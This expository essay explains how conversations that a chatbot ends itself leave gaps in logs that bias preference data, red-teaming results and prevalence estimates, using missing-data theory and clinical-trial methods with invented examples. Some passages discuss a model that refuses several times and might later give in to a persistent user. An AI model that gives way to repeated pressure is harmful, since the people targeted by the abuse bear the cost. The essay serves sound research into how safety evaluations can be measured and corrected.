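# How model-initiated conversation endings could bias training feedback and safety evaluations

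## What is missing from a log when the model ends the conversation

Some chatbots can end a conversation. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability for rare cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. After the model ends a conversation, the user can send no more messages in it (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). An *exit* is the model's act of ending a conversation, and the *continuation* is the unobserved turns and ratings that would have followed without the exit.

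The loss matters because developers train new models on old conversations and use them to measure how safe a model is and how badly people behave toward it. Conversations that the model ends are mostly hostile, so the missing data come from the part of the traffic that safety researchers care about most.

In this invented example, a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A user asks for help with a job application, gets it, and gives the second reply a thumbs up. At turn three, the user asks for a string of abusive messages to send to a manager who rejected an earlier application. The model refuses and offers to help with a complaint instead. The user asks again at turns four and five, with insults, and the model refuses both times. At turn six, the user asks once more, and the model writes a short closing message and ends the conversation.

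*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a *log* as any record that the use of an AI system produces: the user's messages, the model's replies, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. By that definition, the log of this conversation is fairly complete. It contains six turns, one rating and the exit.

The log ends after turn six, so it doesn't show what would have happened next. The user might have given up, or apologised and gone back to the job application. The model might also have given in at turn nine and written the messages. That last outcome is plausible. When Dubois and colleagues built an automated check for refusals in cybersecurity tests, they decided against stopping at the first refusal, because models can refuse at first and comply later. Three refusals and an exit look like a firm refusal, but the log can't show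 whether the model would have kept refusing.

Other records may show what the user did after the model ended the conversation. Anthropic lets the user start a new chat immediately, edit an earlier message and retry from there, or rate the closing message with a thumbs up or down. An analyst who can link these records to the ended conversation has some evidence, but a retry from an edited message doesn't show how the original conversation would have continued.

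Filtering the logs can also lose more data than the exit itself did. In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues remove incomplete runs before starting the analysis. This is routine for a set of hacking challenges, and they add that whether to exclude, fill in or keep incomplete logs depends on the goals of the analysis. But if someone applies the same filter to chat logs, and the system marks ended conversations as incomplete, the filter also removes the first six turns, including the thumbs up at turn two.

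### What the logs are for

One use of conversation logs is to provide *preference data* for training. These data record which replies people judged better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common forms, in which a person either compares two answers to the same prompt or marks a single answer with a thumbs up or down. Developers typically use these judgments to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. When the chatbot ends a conversation, the log lacks every judgment that would have come after that point.

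The missing turns also matter in testing. In *red-teaming*, people or teams search a system for vulnerabilities and ways to misuse it. For AI, this often means looking for inputs that induce undesirable behaviour (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Testers usually report the share of attempts that get the harmful output. If the model ends the conversation at turn six, the tester has not got that output, but also doesn't know whether three more turns would have produced it.

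Ending a conversation can also affect measures of *prevalence*, the share of messages, conversations or users that show a given behaviour in a given period. On social media, the unit is usually the view. Facebook (2019) compared its method to sampling air to estimate the concentration of a pollutant, since a post that a million people saw is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post that one person saw. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) divides the day's views of violating content by the day's views of all content. A private chat has no audience to weight by, so the result depends more on whether the unit is the message, the conversation or the user. The user in the invented conversation would probably have sent more insults after turn six, so the exit lowers the count of abusive messages without changing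 the count of abusive conversations.

### Three ways for data to go missing

How much a gap in the data harms an analysis depends on why the data are missing. The standard classification of these reasons goes back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), which examines when an analyst can ignore the process that caused the data to be missing.

Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as whether the user would like the reply at turn seven (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let R = 1 if the log contains Y and R = 0 if it does not. Let X be everything the log contains. This notation treats a reply the model never wrote as a missing value, which is open to dispute.

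**Missing completely at random.** Whether Y is missing has nothing to do with any data, seen or unseen:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates data missing completely at random (MCAR) with a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A similar case in chat logs is a server fault that cuts off one conversation in a thousand, regardless of what is in it. But if the fault is equally likely to occur in any minute, longer conversations are more likely to be cut off, and the missing data are no longer MCAR.

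**Missing at random.** Once X is taken into account, whether Y is missing does not depend on Y itself:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

Suppose the model ends 60% of the conversations that contain three or more insults, and its choice of which to end is unrelated to how the next reply would have been received. Then the remaining 40% can represent the whole group. If the model ended all of them, the condition would still technically hold, but there would be no remaining conversations to learn from. Surveys have the same problem with people who do not answer. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a survey on adult education that women were more likely to answer than men. The survey had recorded sex, and weighting by it resolved the problem.

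Data are **missing not at random** when whether Y is missing depends on Y even after X is taken into account, so that P(R = 1 | X, Y) still changes with Y. Suppose the analyst's table records only the number of insults, and among conversations with equal counts the model ends those with the most menacing tone, where the next reply would have been received worst. The remaining conversations then overstate how well the model's replies would be received overall. The National Research Council gives a similar example from surveys, which people who do volunteer work answer more readily than people who don't. This gap persists within demographic groups, so the usual adjustments cannot remove it.

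Writers have not always used these terms in the same way. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's 1976 paper never mentions "missing completely at random". Rubin wrote instead of observed data being "observed at random", and that condition together with "missing at random" amounts to a version of what later writers call missing completely at random. For methods that fit a full probability model to the data, Rubin showed that missing at random is enough to ignore the process that causes data to be missing, given a technical condition on the model's parameters. For inferences based on sampling distributions, such as an ordinary average with its confidence interval, he required the data to be both missing at random and observed at random, so missing at random alone does not justify averaging whatever data are left.

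When the model ends a conversation, the missing data are arguably missing at random by construction. A language model has no information about the user's mood or plans beyond the text it receives. If X includes all of that text, the model's exit can depend only on X and the chance involved in generating the output. The same argument doesn't apply when a user closes the window, because the user's boredom or disgust may never appear in the log.

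But the argument holds only if the analyst can see everything that influenced the exit. If the model generates hidden reasoning first, that reasoning can influence both the exit and the reply that would have taken its place. Dubois and colleagues note that whether analysts can see this reasoning depends on the model and the setup. An analyst may also reduce six turns of text to a few columns, such as a hostility score and a topic, and the analysis then misses anything the columns leave out. These points are inferred from how the models work, not from measurements. The log can't show whether the values are missing at random, because testing that would require the missing values. *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) states the general rule that nobody can determine this from a dataset.

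### How far the average moves

The error in an average over the observed cases has an exact formula. The true average is a mix of the observed and the missing:

E[Y] = P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0) × E[Y | R = 0]

Subtract this from the observed average, E[Y | R = 1], and use the fact that 1 − P(R = 1) = P(R = 0):

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = P(R = 0) × (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 0])

The bias equals the share of data missing times the difference between the averages of the observed and missing data. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) splits its population the same way for surveys inside a software product, but its formula has the opposite sign. Analysts tend to know only the share missing. The National Research Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the resulting bias.

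Suppose that 100 of 10,000 conversations turn hostile and the model ends 60 of those. Users would like the next reply 80% of the time in ordinary conversations and 20% of the time in hostile ones. If the model had replied in every conversation, the overall rate would be (9,900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2) / 10,000, or 79.4%. The log has only 9,940 of those replies, and their rate is (9,900 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 9,940, or 79.76%. The formula gives the same bias, since 0.6% missing times a gap of about 60 percentage points is about 0.36 points.

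For anyone tracking overall satisfaction, that is close to nothing. Yet 60% of the hostile data are gone.

The effect of these exits on estimates for hostile conversations depends on which 60 the model ended. In the version above, the exits are unrelated to how the next reply would have been rated, so the 40 remaining conversations still show a like rate of 20%. The estimate is only less precise, with a standard error of about 6 points instead of the 4 that all 100 would give. If the model instead ended the worst conversations, where the like rate would have been 10%, the remaining 40 would show 35%, even though the true average for hostile conversations is still 20%.

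| Invented example | Nothing missing | Exits unrelated to the next reply | Exits fall on the worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile conversations with a next reply | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Like rate, hostile conversations | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| Like rate, all conversations | 79.4% | 79.8% | 79.8% |

The hostile figure is now off by 15 points, but the overall figure is the same to one decimal place, so a reader who checks only the bottom row can't tell the two situations apart.

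Exits distort safety statistics more than satisfaction scores because nearly all the events that safety statistics count occur in the small group of hostile conversations. Suppose, as another invented example, that the next reply is harmful in 5% of hostile conversations and never in ordinary ones. If no replies were missing, we would expect 5 harmful replies in 10,000. After the 60 exits, we would expect 2 in 9,940. The harmful reply rate falls by only 0.03 percentage points, a twelfth of the bias in the like rate, but that is a three-fifths drop in the measure of how readily the model gives way.

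Analysts who rely on rules of thumb about missing data would miss this problem. The National Research Council reports that US government surveys must include an analysis of nonresponse bias when the expected response rate is below 80%. A log that is 99.4% complete is well above that threshold. The hostile conversations, at 40%, are far below it, but analysts would notice only if they checked those conversations separately. The council also says that nonresponse bias belongs to a particular estimate, not to a survey as a whole. Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to oversample rare but critical categories, which is good advice but helps only with conversations that have something left to sample.

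Collecting more data does not reduce the bias if the share of data missing and the gap between missing and recorded data stay the same. The confidence interval only narrows around the wrong number. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that in election polls, when the chance of responding is correlated with the answer, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

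In the invented example, 9,940 replies give a 95% interval of about 0.8 points either side of 79.8%, which still covers the true 79.4%. If every count were a thousand times larger, the interval would be 0.025 points either side, and the true value would be about 28 standard errors from the estimate. An error of a third of a point is small for most purposes, but it matters when a team compares a model that can exit with one that can't, sees likes go up by 0.4 points, and concludes that the new model writes better replies.

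## How clinical trials handle patients who drop out

Patients in clinical trials often stop taking a treatment because it isn't working or is making them ill. The groups that remain are then no longer comparable, even if the trial assigned patients at random. The same problem arises when a team compares a chatbot that can end conversations with one that can't. Most of the methods that trial statisticians use can also be applied to conversations the chatbot ends, though some work poorly there.

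Losses in a clinical trial can be large. *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) reports on CATIE, a US trial that randomly assigned 1,493 patients to one of five drugs and planned to follow them for up to 18 months. Of the 1,432 patients in the main analysis, 1,061 (74%) stopped taking their assigned drug early. The rate ranged from 64% on olanzapine to 82% on quetiapine.

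The trial also recorded why patients stopped. Across the five groups, 428 stopped by their own decision, 340 because the drug wasn't working well enough, 213 because of side effects they couldn't tolerate, and 80 for other reasons. The largest category is one of the least informative, since a patient's own decision could reflect side effects, disappointment with the drug, or neither.

Only 371 patients completed the 18 months on the drug they had started with, and their average symptoms would be a poor measure of how well the drugs work. Patients who were younger or had worse symptoms at the start tended to stop sooner. The reasons for stopping also differed by drug, so the patients who remained in each group had been selected differently. Lack of efficacy led 28% of the quetiapine group to stop, compared with 15% of the olanzapine group, while 19% stopped olanzapine because of intolerable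 side effects, compared with 10% for risperidone.

Lieberman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the time until a patient stopped the drug, for any reason, as their main outcome. They argued that stopping is a major problem in treating schizophrenia and that it reflects both the patient's and the doctor's judgments of benefits and side effects. By this measure olanzapine did best, with a median of 9.2 months before stopping, against 4.6 for quetiapine. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a patient who stops in month four because of weight gain from one who stops that month because hallucinations returned.

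To analyze symptoms despite the missing scores, the researchers fitted a statistical model that assumed the scores were missing at random, meaning that a patient's recorded history accounted for any link between leaving and the missing scores. In this analysis, olanzapine had the largest early improvement, and its advantage shrank over time. The advantage may really have shrunk, but the estimated gap would also have shrunk if patients doing badly on the other drugs left faster and their last recorded scores didn't fully reflect how badly they were doing.

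### Deciding what to estimate

CATIE's two analyses answer different questions, and drug regulators now expect researchers to state a trial's question before choosing a method. This guidance is in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which issues common technical guidelines for drug regulators and companies.

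The central term is the *estimand*, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. A definition such as "the difference in average symptoms at month 18" is incomplete because it doesn't specify how to handle a patient who stopped the drug in month four. ICH calls stopping an *intercurrent event*, which is something that happens after treatment begins and affects either the meaning or the existence of later measurements. A model's exit fits this definition well if the conversation is treated as the treatment. A server fault that deletes half a log doesn't fit, because it only loses data. ICH makes the same distinction between a patient who stops the drug and a patient who leaves the study.

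The guideline describes five strategies for handling an intercurrent event. The table applies each one to a symptom score and then to an exit.

| Strategy | When a patient stops the drug | When a model ends a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the month-18 score, whatever the patient took after stopping | Use whatever the user does next, including in new chats |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the month-18 score if the patient had not stopped | Estimate the next reply or rating if the model had not exited |
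| Composite variable | Count stopping as a treatment failure | Count the exit itself as an outcome |
| While on treatment | Use the scores from before the patient stopped | Use the turns up to the exit |
| Principal stratum | Compare two drugs among patients who would stay on either | Compare two models on conversations that neither would end |

Under *treatment policy*, analysts use the outcome whether or not the event occurred. ICH says that this is generally impossible for terminal events such as death, because there is no later value. An exit is terminal only for the conversation, since users of Anthropic's service can open a new chat immediately. An analyst can therefore use this strategy to count the abusive messages a user sends in the week after an exit, but not to count abusive messages in turns seven to twelve of a conversation that stopped at turn six.

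The *hypothetical* strategy needs a precise scenario. ICH's example is the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication", which could mean that no medication was available or that the patient didn't need any. Similarly, "if the model had not ended the conversation" could mean that the model could not exit and had to answer the sixth demand for abusive messages, or that the user had calmed down and the model had no reason to exit. Users would probably rate the next reply very differently in these two cases. A developer can create only the first case, by switching off the model's ability to exit.

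With a *composite variable*, the analyst has to decide how to score an exit. In a trial this is often easy, since a patient who stops because of toxicity has plainly not had a successful treatment. A model's exit might count as a success in a test of whether it resists harmful requests, but as a failure in a measure of whether users get help. In the invented example from the previous section, the model ended 60 of 100 hostile conversations, and users liked the next reply in 14 of the remaining 40. Counting each exit as a dislike gives a like rate of 14%. This is a valid measure of how often a hostile conversation led to a reply the user liked, but it isn't an estimate of the 20% of users who would have liked the next reply if the model had always given one.

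The *while on treatment* strategy can mislead when patients stay on treatment for different lengths of time, as CATIE's hospital admissions show. In the olanzapine group, 11% of patients were admitted because their schizophrenia got worse, compared with 15% to 20% in the other groups. But olanzapine patients also stayed on their drug longer, so they had more time to be admitted. After adjustment for time on treatment, the gap was wider, with 0.29 admissions per person-year on olanzapine and 0.45 to 0.66 in the other groups. For any estimate of this kind, ICH advises also reporting when the intercurrent events happened. Similarly, a chatbot that ends conversations at turn three has fewer chances to write something harmful than one that continues to turn ten.

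Applied to two models, the *principal stratum* strategy would compare them using only the conversations that neither would end. This differs from comparing whatever conversations remain under each model. Suppose one model ends a conversation at the first insult and another only after repeated threats. The first model's remaining conversations are less hostile, so its ratings look better even if the two write identical replies. Using only conversations that neither would end makes the comparison fair, but each conversation took place with one model, and nobody saw what the other would have done. ICH warns that identifying such a group usually takes strong assumptions.

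### Whether turns nobody wrote are missing data

Someone could object that a conversation that ended at turn six has no missing data, unlike a trial with a lost questionnaire, because the model never wrote a reply at turn seven.

ICH's guideline supports part of this objection. It reserves the term "missing data" for uncollected data that would be meaningful for a given estimand, and separates these from data that do not exist. Measurements after a patient's death generally don't count as missing. Under the guideline, the same uncollected data can be missing for one estimand and irrelevant to another.

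This solves the problem for some uses of chat logs. If a company wants to know how many abusive messages its chatbot received in March, the messages that users would have sent after an exit don't belong in the count, so the company can get the right number from a complete log. It can also use the log to calculate the share of conversations that ended in an exit.

The objection fails when the estimand depends on what the model would have done next. For example, an analyst may want to know how often a model gives in if a hostile user keeps pushing, or which replies hostile users would have preferred. Even if the analyst calls the reply at turn seven "hypothetical" instead of "missing", they still have to collect new data or fill the gap with an assumption. It is also strange to imagine a symptom score for a patient who has died, whereas a chatbot that couldn't end the conversation would certainly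 have produced some reply.

If the estimand concerns users, the gap may be missing data in the ordinary sense. The user's messages in a new chat exist, but the analyst lacks them only because nobody linked the two records.

### Why the log fits more than one explanation

When an estimand does need the unseen values, the analyst can't tell from a log whether those values are missing at random, as the previous section noted. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves this in general.

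Their argument starts by splitting any model of the full data into two factors:

P(seen, unseen, R) = P(seen, R) × P(unseen | seen, R)

Here R records which values are present. An analyst can check only the first factor against the data. The second describes values that were never recorded, so it comes entirely from the model's assumptions. Any model in which missingness depends on the unseen values can therefore be turned into one in which data are missing at random, and the new model fits the recorded data exactly as well. The new model keeps the first factor and replaces the second with one in which the unseen values have the same distribution, given the seen values, whether or not they are missing.

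For example, the log of the 100 hostile conversations contains 14 likes, 26 dislikes and 60 exits, and at least two explanations fit these counts.

| Invented example | Exits unrelated to the next reply | Exits fall on the worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Like rate if the model always replied | 35% | 20% |
| Chance of a reply when the user would like it | 40% | 70% |
| Chance of a reply when the user would dislike it | 40% | 32.5% |
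| Likes in the log | 14 | 14 |
| Dislikes in the log | 26 | 26 |
| Exits | 60 | 60 |

Both columns predict the logged counts perfectly, so no test on those counts can distinguish them. Statisticians have published tests of the missing-at-random assumption against specific alternatives. Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test is valid only if the alternative model is correct, which nobody can check.

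### Modelling the unseen values

Statisticians who suspect that data are missing not at random have two standard ways to write down a model. They split the joint distribution of the outcome Y and the indicator R in opposite orders:

Selection model: P(Y, R) = P(Y) × P(R | Y)

Pattern-mixture model: P(Y, R) = P(Y | R) × P(R)

A selection model describes the outcome in the whole population and then the chance of recording each value. In a blood pressure example from *Nonignorable missing data*, the chance of having a reading rises from 65% at 100 mmHg to 100% at 200 mmHg, so about 12% of the readings are missing, mostly low ones. Davidian (2017), in *Pattern Mixture Models*, notes one advantage of this form, that the distribution of the full data appears explicitly. A drawback is that the analyst has to specify how missingness depends on values that are missing.

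The best-known selection model comes from the economist James Heckman, who developed it in the 1970s for problems such as wages, which researchers see only for people with jobs. It has one equation for the outcome and one for whether the outcome is recorded:

Y = xβ + ε

R = 1 if zγ + u > 0, and R = 0 otherwise

The letters x and z stand for recorded characteristics, and ε and u for everything else that matters. If ε and u are correlated, the recorded cases are a biased sample even after accounting for x. Heckman assumed that ε and u follow a joint normal distribution, with u scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average among recorded cases is then

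E[Y | x, z, R = 1] = xβ + ρσ × φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ)

where ρ is the correlation between ε and u, σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. An analyst first estimates γ from who has a recorded outcome, computes the ratio φ/Φ for each case, and adds it to the outcome regression as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ, and the remaining coefficients estimate β without the selection bias.

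The method works well only if z includes a variable that affects whether the outcome is recorded but has no direct effect on the outcome. Economists call this an *exclusion restriction*. Without one, the correction depends entirely on the normal curve being right. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, looked for such a variable in a study of Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, but every characteristic that predicted employment could plausibly affect wages too. Chat logs have the same problem, because nearly everything that makes a model end a conversation also affects how the user would receive its next reply. A suitable variable would have to come from outside the conversation, such as a randomly assigned setting that makes exits slightly more or less likely.

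Pattern-mixture models group cases by which data are missing. Little (1993), in *Pattern-Mixture Models for Multivariate Incomplete Data*, described one distribution for cases with a recorded value, another for cases without one, and the share of cases in each group. The overall average is the average of the two groups weighted by those shares, as in the bias formula in the previous section. Because the second group's outcomes are unseen, the analyst has to add an assumption that ties them to the first group's. The simplest is that cases with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both groups, which amounts to missing at random.

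Little followed this with *A Class of Pattern-Mixture Models for Normal Incomplete Data*, about two normally distributed variables, one of which is sometimes missing. Suppose y is the user's rating of the next reply and x is an automated prediction of that rating, available for every conversation. Missingness may depend in any way at all on the combination x + ky, where k sets how much the unseen rating matters relative to the prediction. The estimated mean of y is then

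mean of recorded y + b × (mean of all x − mean of x where y is recorded)

b = (s_xy + k × s_yy) / (s_xx + k × s_xy)

where s_xx and s_yy are the variances, and s_xy the covariance, among conversations with a recorded rating. With k = 0, missingness depends only on the prediction, and b is the ordinary regression slope.

In an invented example, both variances are 1, the covariance is 0.5, and the average prediction is 0.3 lower across all conversations than across rated ones. The correction is −0.15 if k = 0 and −0.30 if k = 1, and it approaches −0.60 as k goes to infinity. Every number in the formula except k comes from the log.

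### Finding where the conclusion changes

The data can't establish which assumption about patients who dropped out is correct, so analysts vary the assumption and check how the results change. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*. One common form is the *tipping-point analysis*, in which analysts look for the assumption at which the conclusion changes.

Here is an invented trial. Of 100 patients in the treatment arm, 70 finish, with an average improvement of 10 points. The control arm has no dropouts and improves by 8. Suppose the 30 treated dropouts improved by d points less than those who finished. The average for the treatment arm is then

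0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − d) = 10 − 0.3d

and its advantage over the control arm is 2 − 0.3d.

| Dropouts' shortfall, d | Dropouts' average improvement | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 6.7 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.0 |

The treatment's advantage disappears at d = 6.7, which would mean its dropouts improved by only 3.3 points, less than half the control average. A doctor can judge whether that is plausible. It might be if patients left because the drug made them ill, but not if they mostly left because they moved house.

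The result can lose statistical significance well before the advantage disappears. Suppose the standard error of the difference is 0.8, another invented number, and ignore the extra uncertainty from filling in missing values. The 95% interval includes zero once the advantage falls below about 1.57, which happens at d = 1.4, so dropouts would need to do only slightly worse than finishers for the result to lose significance.

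Dropout in the control arm can partly cancel the effect. If 20% of control patients also left, and they fell short of the control patients who finished by the same d, the advantage would be 2 − 0.1d. It would vanish only at d = 20, so the bias comes mostly from the difference between the two dropout rates.

In general, the tipping point is the observed advantage divided by the share missing, provided the other arm is complete. The more conversations a model ends, the smaller the difference needed to erase its lead. In the hostile conversations described earlier, the logged like rate was 35% and the model ended 60% of them. Suppose an older model that can't exit scored 25% on similar conversations. The new model's 10-point lead disappears if the like rate in the ended conversations would have been 16.7 points lower than in the rest. If the model ended the worst conversations, as in the second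 column of the earlier table, the like rate in them would have been 25 points lower, and the new model would be 5 points worse than the old one.

ICH recommends choosing these sensitivity analyses in advance, keeping the estimand fixed, and changing assumptions in a structured way, so that readers can see which assumption changed the result. Switching from the hypothetical strategy to the composite one changes the estimand, so comparing the two results may be useful but doesn't test whether the first was robust.

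In *reference-based imputation*, the analyst uses the control arm to fill in a treated patient's missing scores, instead of choosing d freely. The reasoning is that someone who stops a drug stops benefiting from it. In the simplest version, often called "jump to reference", the patient's expected outcome moves to the control average immediately after dropout. In the invented trial, the 30 dropouts would get an average improvement of 8, which corresponds to d = 2 and an advantage of 1.4.

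This works best when the reference group resembles what the dropouts went on to experience. For an exit, the natural reference is a set of similar conversations with an older model that couldn't end them. Those conversations contain the later turns, but if the older model also refused less firmly or wrote worse replies, the filled-in turns would have the same faults. Another option in ICH's guideline is to use data from patients who stopped the drug but stayed in the study. Chat logs have no equivalent for the later turns of a conversation, because an exit ends both the treatment and the observation at once.

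### Weighting the conversations that remain

*Inverse probability weighting* leaves the unseen values alone and makes the recorded ones count for more. Let π(X) = P(R = 1 | X) be the chance that a case with recorded characteristics X has an outcome in the log. The estimated average over n cases is

(1/n) × Σ R × Y / π(X)

Conversations without an outcome contribute zero, and a logged conversation that had a one-in-four chance of being logged counts four times. If the data are missing at random and π, the estimated probability of being logged, is correct, each conversation counts once on average, whatever its outcome would have been.

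For example, take 1,000 invented hostile conversations. In 600 of them the user sends mild insults, and the model ends half. Users like the next reply in 120 of the 300 that continue. In the other 400 the user makes threats, and the model ends 95%. That leaves 20, with 2 likes. The raw like rate is 122 out of 320, or 38%. Weighting gives each mild conversation a weight of 2 and each threatening one a weight of 20:

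(120 × 2 + 2 × 20) / 1,000 = 28%

The estimate now counts threatening conversations in the right proportion, but it depends heavily on just 20 of them. If one more of those 20 had received a like, the estimate would be 30% instead of 28%.

If the model had ended all 400 threatening conversations, π would be zero for them, and no weighting could make up for the missing data. Statisticians call the requirement that π be above zero everywhere *overlap* or *positivity*. Clinical trials often meet it at least roughly, because even very ill patients sometimes stay. It is less safe to assume for exits, because a developer may want the model to end every conversation of a certain kind. The more consistently the model follows such a rule, the less weighting can correct for the missing conversations.

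Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, write a similar formula for ratings that are missing not at random:

E[Y] = Σ y × P(Y = y, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y = y)

The sum runs over the possible ratings. The denominator now depends on the rating, so it can't be calculated from the log. One example is a customer service platform, where people with very good or very bad experiences may be more likely to leave a rating.

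### Bounds that don't need to know why data are missing

Chen and colleagues then let the unknown denominators take every value that is consistent with the log. For ratings from 1 to M, the average must lie between

P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0)

and

P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + M × P(R = 0)

The lower limit on the average rating is calculated by setting all missing ratings to 1, and the upper limit by setting them all to M, the top of the scale. These limits are called *worst-case bounds*, and the distance between them is (M − 1) × P(R = 0), where P(R = 0) is the proportion of ratings that are missing. If 10% of ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the bounds are 0.4 points apart. Narrowing this range requires an additional assumption.

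For the invented log of 10,000 conversations with 60 exits, the bounds on the overall like rate are only 0.6 percentage points apart, which is good enough for most purposes. For the 100 hostile conversations, the bounds are 14% and 74%. The count of harmful replies is even less certain. If the log contains 2, there could have been between 2 and 62 without the exits.

To narrow such bounds, Chen and colleagues had language models score customer service dialogues, for example on how satisfied the customer seemed. The scores can be inaccurate, but they must not help predict whether a rating is missing once the true rating and other recorded characteristics are known. In experiments that combined real dialogues with simulated elements, using the scores narrowed the bounds by about 89%.

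The assumption is reasonable when customers decide whether to fill in a form. It is much harder to defend when a model ends a conversation, because the model is responding to the same text that the scoring model reads. If the score reflects threats in that text, it would help predict the exit even if the analyst already knew how the user would have rated the next reply.

Lee's Job Corps study offers another way to get narrower bounds, this time on the difference between two randomly assigned groups. Researchers could see wages only for people in work, and the programme itself changed how many people worked. *Lee bounds* assume that the treatment pushes everyone in the same direction, so that it may bring people into the recorded group or take them out of it, but not both. The steps are:

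1. Calculate the share of each group with a recorded outcome. Call the larger share q₁ and the smaller q₀.
2. In the group with the larger share, the excess is (q₁ − q₀) / q₁ of its recorded outcomes.
3. Remove that fraction from the top of the group's outcomes and compare the averages. Then put them back, remove the same fraction from the bottom, and compare again.

The two comparisons give the lowest and highest possible effects on people whose outcomes would be recorded in either group. The width of this interval depends on how much the share of missing outcomes differs between the groups, so it can be narrow even when both shares are large, as long as they are nearly equal. At week 90 of the Job Corps study, wages were missing for about 54% of people, yet Lee estimated that the programme raised wages by between 4.2% and 4.3%. By the end of the four-year follow-up, the data ruled out effects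 below −3.7% or above 11.2%, while the worst-case bounds ran from −75% to 80%.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applied Lee bounds to conversations with chatbots. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the fourth, they decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity. The share of participants who never gave the final answer was 5.0%, 4.3%, 4.9% and 3.5% in the four experiments.

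In the first two experiments, fewer people dropped out of the AI and control groups than out of the groups with human persuaders. In the last two, attrition was unrelated to the type of conversation partner. The uneven dropout could bias the comparison either way. If the people who left human persuaders were the least convinced, the humans would look more persuasive than they were. If they were open to persuasion but tired of waiting for replies, the AI's lead would look too large.

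Even with dropout this low, worst-case bounds can be too wide to show whether there is an effect. In the second experiment, the AI beat coached elite debaters by 4.1 points. If each group had lost 4.3% of its participants, the worst-case range for that lead would run from about −0.4 to 8.2 points, which includes zero. Hackenburg and colleagues report that the Lee bounds on the AI's advantage over humans stayed above zero. This is fairly strong evidence that uneven dropout didn't create the result, because Lee bounds allow for the least favourable pattern of dropout that fits their assumptions.

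Far more people dropped out before a follow-up survey about five to ten months after the conversations. Of roughly 4,000 participants in the first three experiments, 2,782 answered it. But return rates did not differ between the AI and human groups, and the AI's remaining advantage of 1.5 points held up when the analysis used weighting and bounds to account for dropout.

Lee bounds are much less useful when one group can lose most of its data. Suppose a team randomly gives hostile users one of two chatbots that differ only in whether they can exit. The one that can't exit answers all 100 of its conversations, and users like 20 of the replies. The other answers 40 and ends the remaining 60, and users like 14 of its replies, or 35%. To match the 40 replies in the second group, the team has to trim 60 from the first. Removing only dislikes leaves a like rate of 50%, and removing all 20 likes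 along with 40 dislikes leaves 0%. The ability to exit could therefore have lowered the like rate by as much as 15 points or raised it by as much as 35. Even this range applies only to conversations that the model would have left open, so it excludes the 60 that it ended.

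## Chatbots that can end a conversation, and which conversations they end

Methods from clinical trials can recover more or less of the missing data depending on what makes a chatbot end a conversation. Developers have used different rules, from a fixed number of turns to the model's own judgement, and each rule leaves different data missing from the log.

### When Claude ends a conversation

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude could end a conversation in two situations. The first is when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts to redirect the conversation have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange. The second is when the user explicitly asks Claude to end the chat. Anthropic also told the models not to end a conversation when someone might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

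Anthropic built the tool mainly as a precaution in case its models have welfare that matters morally, which it considers highly uncertain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found that the model tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. It did so mostly when the simulated user kept pushing after repeated refusals, and the rules for real users follow the same pattern.

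A chatbot ends a hostile conversation only after several refusals, so a user who gives up after the first one never triggers an ending. The hostile conversations it ends therefore come mostly from persistent users, who would probably have kept sending hostile messages. When a chatbot ends a conversation at the user's request, little or nothing is missing because the user meant to stop. If the log records both kinds of ending as the same event, an analyst who fills in hostile turns after every ending will add abuse to conversations that users had meant to stop.

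The exception for people at risk increases their share of the conversations that stay open. In the earlier invented example, the model ended 60 of 100 hostile conversations. If the user might be at risk in 20 of the 100, the model ends none of those 20 and 60 of the other 80. Users at risk then make up half of the 40 remaining conversations, up from a fifth of the original 100. If the log marks which users were at risk, an analyst can correct for this by counting each of the other 20 conversations four times. Without that mark, the log will make hostile conversations seem to involve mental health crises much more often than they do.

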